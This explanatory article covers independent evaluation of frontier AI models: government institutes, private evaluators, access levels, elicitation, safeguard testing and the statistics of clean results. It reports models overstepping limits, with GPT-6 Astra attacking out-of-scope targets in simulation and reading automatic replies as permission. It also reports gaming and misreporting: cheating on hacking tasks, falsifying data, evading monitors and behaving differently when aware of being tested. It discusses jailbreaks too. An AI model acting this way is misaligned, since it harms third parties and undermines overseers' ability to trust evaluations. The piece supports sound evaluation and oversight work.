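# Independent evaluation authorities for AI systems: what they can do, where they fall short, and whether they should control release

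## What an AI evaluation authority is and who evaluates models today

An AI evaluation authority is a body outside an AI company that tests the company's models and checks its claims about their safety. It has a standing public role under a law, a government decision or a binding agreement. Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The first such bodies date from November 2023. As of early December 2026, their access to models before release mostly depends on the developer's permission. Some proposals would give an outside body the power to delay or forbid a release.

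The reason for having such a body is that a developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, knows the most about the model but also earns money from releasing it. If the developer misjudges the risk, most of the harm falls on others: for example, a firm whose network a criminal breaks into with the model's help, or a patient who acts on false medical information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that users, insurers, investors and policymakers are affected by AI systems but mostly cannot see how they are built, tested and safeguarded. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) likewise said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that no outsider could verify the results.

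This matters even when a developer is honest, because a company that wants to release a model still chooses which tests to run, when to stop and which results to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that more disclosure would not solve the problem, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want outsiders to have access to the non-public material and explain publicly what it shows.

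### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of a model. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes evaluated the hacking ability of a model called Kimi K3. The evaluation included ExploitBench, a benchmark (a standardised test) that gives a model a software vulnerability and measures how often the model can build a complete attack from it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute, published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

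An audit is broader than an evaluation and checks whether a developer's practices and claims match a stated standard. It may include evaluations, but the auditor can also read internal records, interview staff and examine how well the company guards its models against theft. A developer can fail an audit even if its model passes every evaluation, for instance because the company is already using a more dangerous model internally. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.

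In certification, a recognised body states that a particular system meets a particular standard, and others may rely on that statement. Among American schemes, a Connecticut pilot of May 2026 comes close to this. The state may select up to five "independent verification organisations", expert bodies outside the industry, to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Kalkar and colleagues argue that such a finding should cover only one version of a system in one stated use, and that verifiers should reassess the system when either changes.

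Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to rank them. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and covers the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Several members of the group work for organisations that conduct or promote this kind of assessment, so they have an interest in demand for it, although their modest rating of current practice also applies to their own colleagues' work.

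### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Evaluators test different properties of a model, and a reassuring result on one does not carry over to the rest.

Capability is what a model can do when someone pushes it hard. Testers look for the upper limit, so they often want a version without the usual protections. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have written one.

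Behaviour is what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its operators or going beyond its task. It matters most with agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave a simple example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If an agent books a flight, the final booking may look fine even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which evaluators can find only by checking the record of every step.

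Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and account checks. Evaluators test them by attacking them. The UK government's founding paper outlined plans for automated and manual attacks on whole systems, as well as close examination of single components.

One benchmark can test more than one of these properties. DualChem consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with the American institute and tried it on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were right about half the time and the best about 67 percent, which is a capability result. Scale also found that models usually answered questions even after recognising the possible dual use. That finding concerns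 behaviour and safeguards, and accuracy scores alone would not have shown it.

A release decision depends on both capability and safeguard results. A dangerous capability does not by itself rule out release, since the developer may be able to keep the public from using it, but then it matters a great deal whether the safeguards hold. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards, and the decision has to rest mostly on the capability results.

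### The government bodies

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and called it the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with more focus on crime and national security, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reported. It moved into the Cabinet Office when the government broke up the science department in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute began with a policy paper, not an act of Parliament. The paper states that the institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions.

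The AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' consent. Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2023 that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to deepen access to their future models before public release. The institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and by October the centre was called the Center for Advancing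 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Current federal documents use "SI" to mean AI, although researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine that outperforms people at everything.

The centre's name has changed more than its core work, which is testing models for abilities relevant to national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers among its functions, but does not list any power to hold back a release. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which fits awkwardly with neutral testing.

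Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the centre had no permanent legal standing. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST by statute. The centre has a small budget and no permanent head. The Associated Press said in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

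Most of what the centre can do before a release depends on agreements with five developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024, renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says in general terms that the centre may evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with developers. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes the capability tests described above possible. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

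By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so it is unclear how often the centre tested a model early enough to influence the developer's decision. The agreements are voluntary, and at the time the administration was reportedly still considering an executive order that would make review mandatory.

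It is unclear how much the public learns from these tests. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular systems had ceased. The centre did release a draft for comment on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could manage alone. The draft offers guidance on method, which does not replace findings about a named model.

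The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission created in 2024, has a firmer legal basis because it supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the AI Act. The Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

### The private evaluators, and what "third party" means

Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations outside government evaluate AI models worldwide. Most of the evaluators that developers now turn to are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

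- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that began in 2022 as a team within another research organisation and became independent in 2023. It is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, concentrates on deceptive behaviour.
- Irregular, a company that started in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, tests hacking ability and security.
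- Transluce, a research nonprofit founded in 2024, develops methods for examining how models behave.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is the nonprofit of Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes its purpose as advocacy for outside audits. Its early donors include employees of leading AI companies.

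None of these has a public mandate, so they are evaluators but not evaluation authorities.

The phrase "third party" covers both private evaluators and government institutes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) applies it to any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. These outsiders are independent in different ways. A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, and it can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private body may hold. But it answers to ministers, who may want the industry to grow.

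A nonprofit has no shareholders and may refuse developers' money, as METR does, but it can still need their goodwill. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. A paid auditor is not owned by the developer, but the developer is its client. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised the general problem that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

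All of them depend on developers for access to models. A crash-test laboratory can buy a car from a dealer, but an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. This is true even for evaluators with independent funding or ownership, though a legal right of access could change that.

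### The ladder of powers

An outside body's power to act on its findings is separate from the quality of its tests. The weakest bodies only advise the developer in private. Those with more power may publish their findings, so that customers, insurers and legislators can react. Stronger bodies may certify that a system meets a standard. Still stronger ones may delay a release until a review ends or a fixed period passes, and the strongest may forbid it. A release gate is a rule that gives an outside body the power to delay or forbid a release.

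| Body | Highest power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Publish | Access by consent; no "safe" label and no say over release |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Publish | Voluntary agreements; few recent findings on named models |
| EU AI Office | Restrict or withdraw | Acts on models already on the market; no general approval before release |
| METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, Transluce | Publish | Access and publication depend on terms agreed with the developer |
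| Accenture at Anthropic | Advise | Works under contract to the developer |
| AVERI | None over a given release | Promotes audits and standards for them |

Certification of AI systems exists mainly on paper so far. Besides the Connecticut pilot, a California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets organisations earn official designation as verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require any developer to use one.

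Bodies with less authority can still affect a release. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described to NPR a cycle in which evaluators test a model, the developer fixes what they find, and the evaluators test again before the developer decides whether to release it. After a bad result, the company may postpone the model or release it anyway. An evaluator that can only advise may be unable to tell the public that it objected.

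## How an outside evaluation is carried out before release

Outside evaluators start with a feared harm and decide how much ability would be dangerous. They then choose tasks that measure that ability, obtain access to the model, try to bring out its best performance, attack its safeguards and examine the developer's argument for release. Finally, they write up a finding about one version of one model. Many private evaluators specialise in one kind of harm and take on only some of these steps.

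### From a feared harm to a test

Evaluators can't test whether a model is "dangerous in biology" until they specify who would do the harm, what that person wants to achieve, and at what point he or she would fail without the model's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published on 3 September with the company's most capable public model, describes a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that such a person mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge of what to do when an experiment goes wrong, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. If novices fail for some other reason, such as being unable to get the materials, high scores on these tests would overstate the danger.

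The next step is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, a model is "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the full engineering work without human intervention.

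OpenAI turns these descriptions into numbers by comparing the model with experts. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI set its mark at 31 percent, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.8 percent. On a second test, the mark was 54 percent, based on the performance of 19 scientists with doctorates, and Astra scored 41.4 percent. Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High.

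The 80th-percentile threshold is a convention. A model that outscores 80% of virologists on written questions may or may not enable a novice to do the laboratory work, and OpenAI concedes that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its conclusion. OpenAI also chose these thresholds itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, since an auditor who only confirms the results of tests the developer chose can't tell whether those were the right tests.

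Evaluators can make tests of hacking more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of tasks called FrontierCyber, in which the model must attack current commercial software and hardware to reach an objective that the testers can verify. The testers don't plant any weaknesses, which makes the tasks more realistic than puzzles with known solutions. It also makes them harder to prepare, because the testers don't know in advance whether a solution exists.

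The UK's AI Security Institute took a similar approach with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, solved it in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test can distinguish between generations of models, but it can no longer measure the limits of the newest ones.

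Testers also set a boundary for each task by telling the model which systems it may attack. They do this partly for safety and partly because an attack on any other system is itself a finding. They must also enforce the boundary technically, because during one of the AI Security Institute's tests in 2026, agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran Zero Energy without internet access. That is safer, but a human attacker would have had internet access.

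### What each kind of access allows

In the simplest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, evaluators send the model queries and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum. Querying the model provides evidence about the system itself rather than a document's description of it. The method works whatever the model's internal design and is easy to repeat many times.

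Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious audit needs more than the ability to query a model. A tester who can only send queries sees only how the model responds to the questions they thought to ask. If the model refuses or answers badly, the tester cannot easily tell whether an ability is missing or hidden. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum access for an evaluation may not be enough for a rigorous audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products.

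**A version with safeguards removed** lets an evaluator measure ability without refusals getting in the way. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.3 percent on 60 questions, below the 80 percent mark, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The true score lies somewhere between, and testing a version that did not refuse would have shown it. Evaluators should also state exactly which safeguards the developer removed, because switching off the outer filters leaves the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

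**Visible reasoning** is the text that many models write before they answer or act. It can show why a model did something when its actions alone do not. But developers often supply only a summary, and sometimes even that is missing. When the UK institute tested Astra, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing from long simulated attacks. It also found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning could in principle leave out anything that would reveal misconduct.

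Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, helps evaluators tell whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of one safeguard for open-weight protein models, filtering dangerous material out of their training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning, which an evaluator who could only send queries would have missed.

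**Model internals** are the model's parameters and the signals that pass through it as it runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use them to look for sandbagging, which is deliberately weak performance on a test. They also propose that auditors develop a statistical signature for a model to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers receive.

**Training records** help answer questions that no test of the finished model can settle. The UK institute warned that one of its mathematics results for Astra might be too high because the problems could have been in the model's training data. An evaluator with access to that data could check. Records of computing use are also useful, because a company that cannot account for a large amount of it may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

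**Staff interviews** show evaluators where practice differs from written policy. A release checklist may look complete even though the staff who filled it in had no time to do the checks. Evaluators may also learn that the company uses a model internally under unwritten rules.

Giving evaluators more access increases the risk of leaks and theft, which is developers' most reasonable objection. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

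Their four assurance levels combine access with time. The first three look like this:

| Level | Time | Access | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
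| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals; any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; secret training runs of any size that matters | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses unknown to the whole industry |

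Level 4 would add tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several audit teams working independently of one another. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought level 3 would be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Days, weeks and embedded evaluators

Evaluators often get less time than even level 1 assumes. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model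 before release.

Government testers have the same difficulty. The UK institute did not complete the part of its Astra work that would have tested how the model behaves under monitoring during long tasks. It said limited testing time had also reduced the depth of the analysis it did complete.

Short testing windows are a bigger problem when tasks take a long time to run. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median Zero Energy run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. SecureBio had four business days, which spanned six calendar days, enough for three runs of that length in a row. Testers can run many copies at once, but if the first batch exposes an error in the set-up, they have little time to correct it and start again. In Zero Energy, for example, a misconfigured router put the models further inside the network than the institute had intended.

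One response is to place evaluators inside the company, where they can follow a model through development instead of receiving it shortly before launch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

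Anthropic then announced its arrangement with Accenture, which NPR called the first of its kind. As of early December, it appears to be the only one publicly known. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document committing their companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a commitment they could meet with an auditor who visits once a year.

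Embedding evaluators would solve the problem of time and, depending on the terms, could bring them close to the continuous view that level 3 requires. Accenture's evaluators are to have the same access as employees, who see only what their employer lets them see, while a level 3 auditor has the authority to examine any system, process or decision.

### Getting the model's best performance

Once evaluators have access to a model, they have to find out the most it can do, by improving its prompts and tools or by giving it more attempts or computing power. This is called elicitation. If they do it badly, they may report a dangerous model as harmless.

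Evaluators usually cap how much text a model may produce, or how long it may work, before they record a failure. The AI Security Institute found that raising these computing limits changed agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress across the industry. In Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a tester who stopped every run at five hours would have recorded all 12 as failures. The median successful run cost only $168.

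For this reason OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on what a model can do, and the UK institute describes the Zero Energy results in the same way. A capability test can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not. Users will have months to find better prompts and tools than the evaluators found in a week, so a careful evaluator will want the score to be some way below the threshold before calling a model safe because it lacks the capability.

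Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and sometimes it gets the sequence in a way the rules forbid. The institute found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Its staff therefore read the records of the runs by hand before publishing, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. This review also takes time, especially when a single run lasts two days.

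### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguards come in layers. OpenAI lists three against hacking: refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and later detection of users who misbehave. Testers can attack one layer or all of them together, and the results mean different things. For example, the Astra system card gives scores for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. These scores are for the model alone, without the filters that protect the public version. They therefore understate the protection a customer would meet, but they help show what happens when the filters fail.

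A common measure of a model's safeguards is the time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Testers at the AI Security Institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

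If finding a jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, that will deter a casual user but probably not a determined group. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it immediately. The time needed to find one also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so a figure from 2025 may already be out of date.

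Evaluators often test a model's safeguards late. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's biologists first examined the model without the outer filters. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both harmless and dangerous uses, and occasionally included hazardous information in its answers. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group. Such a staged release at least leaves time to fix the filters before everyone has access.

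An evaluator's first judgment of a safeguard can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the American centre's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre had early access, learned how the system worked and then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting them. On further analysis, it found an attack that succeeded about half the time. If the centre had been given only a few days, it might well have stopped at its first conclusion.

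### The safety case and the verdict

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer's two main options for a dangerous ability are to argue that the model lacks it, or that the model has it but safeguards keep people from using it. The AI Security Institute published a template for the first kind of argument in 2024 and an example of the second in 2025.

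OpenAI itself rates Astra as Critical for hacking, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The first argument therefore no longer applies, and the case for release has to rest on safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI makes such an argument in the system card, although not as a full safety case. It reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but argues that release is still acceptable because Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than Sol in its tests. An outside examiner would want to know how well the comparison with Sol supports release, and whether Astra behaves the same way when it recognises a test. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's limitations section to explain that an absence of observed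 failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

How closely outsiders can check a developer's safety case depends on the level of the audit. At level 1, they largely take it on trust. At level 2, they verify most or all of it directly and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, which would reveal whether the developer had reported only the favourable ones.

The evaluator then writes up its conclusions. A useful write-up names the version tested, the test dates, the access the evaluator had, the safeguards that were turned off and the questions left open. The institute's report on Zero Energy does this at length. According to Help Net Security, the report says that no security team was watching the network, that one of the standard Windows protections was off, that the network was small and unusual, and that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human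 attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned readers not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Some parts of a verdict cannot be made public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) describes how its members, all AI developers, approach sharing results in biology. Some information may go to everyone, some only to trusted experts, and some to nobody outside the company. Information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea. This is sensible for biology, but a company could use the same reasoning to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing.

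Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report, and that the public get a version with sensitive parts removed. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In practice, they say, developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what such a report includes or leaves out. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, while for others the public sees only the developer's summary. If a system card includes no unfavorable findings from an outside evaluator, readers often cannot tell whether the evaluator had any.

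### The test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack systems nobody had asked it to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test. The institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, and gave the model a security task inside a simulation, so no live system was at risk. It then counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.

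Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The institute then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the model's task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain the behavior.

The run records also show that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a tester who counted only requests for permission would have rated Astra the most careful of the three.

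The 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use, because the public version has its filters on and few users give it hacking tasks in an environment with tempting targets just out of bounds. The institute names simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real and behaved differently, which could have raised or lowered the rate. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute thought it "possible" that the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than any single rate because all three went through the same kind of test, although they may differ in how readily they recognise a simulation.

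OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. Its system card reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true because OpenAI's simulation covered everyday programming work, while the institute tested a rarer situation that resembled earlier incidents. The developer's average would not have revealed that a model had become worse in one dangerous kind of case while improving overall. The institute adds that its method works for failures that resemble known ones, but finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

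The institute published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the system card came out.

### What a clean result proves

GPT-5.5 had no failures in that test, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. A simple calculation shows how low a failure rate the result supports.

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 3 percent of the time will get through 100 runs without a failure in about 4.8 percent of such series, or roughly one series in 21. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound, and it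 gives the following results:

| Clean runs | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 percent |
| 1,000 | about 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | about 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000 |

The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 failures, respectively, in 48 runs each. If the institute also ran GPT-5.5 48 times, that model could have a true failure rate of about 6 percent, close to Sol's observed rate, and still have shown no failures.

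Small failure rates matter because developers release models to many users. A model that fails in 0.1 percent of tasks and performs a million tasks a day fails a thousand times a day. But ruling out small failure rates is expensive. If each run cost $168, the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and each failure would raise the number of runs needed.

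The bound also relies on assumptions that tests often do not meet. A hundred runs of one scenario provide little evidence about other scenarios. The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. It does not apply to safeguards under attack, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. They keep trying until one works, and can then reuse it.

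## What testing cannot establish about a model

Each time a model passes a test, the highest plausible failure rate falls, but more passes do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. The model may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out, or it may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The tasks may be too easy, too few or too unlike real use. Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is.

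### Abilities that a test does not bring out

Poor elicitation makes a capability score too low. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the test set-up is only a claim about "a testing configuration".

The best recent measurement of this error concerns computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly. These methods were deliberately simple and not tailored to each test, so more skilled elicitation might have raised the scores further.

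| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

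The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The hacking results matter more for safety. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this budget was too small to measure the most they could do. Newer models also scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate progress more with each generation.

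McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of computing used, and to compare generations of models at equal amounts. The upper end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the lower end shows what someone with little money could. If the curve flattens, as it did for HealthBench, testers have some reason to think they have found the limit for that set-up, but they still cannot test the model with tools that nobody has built yet.

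### Models that recognise a test

Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an unusually tidy task or a convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that notices these clues may behave better than it would with customers, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. The AI Security Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then gone beyond their task.

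Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known precedent for a product that behaves differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position and speed. The software ran the full pollution controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

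Volkswagen designed its software to behave this way, but a language model could acquire a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because an unreleased model has no ordinary users and testers have to imitate them.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert misbehaviour. In one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour.

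The rates were higher still in Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra a year later. According to OpenAI, Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the maximum setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Although the apparent improvement is large and the sampling error over 10,000 runs is small, Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that because Astra voiced awareness so often, its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

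*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often showed awareness of being tested that the results were not reliable.

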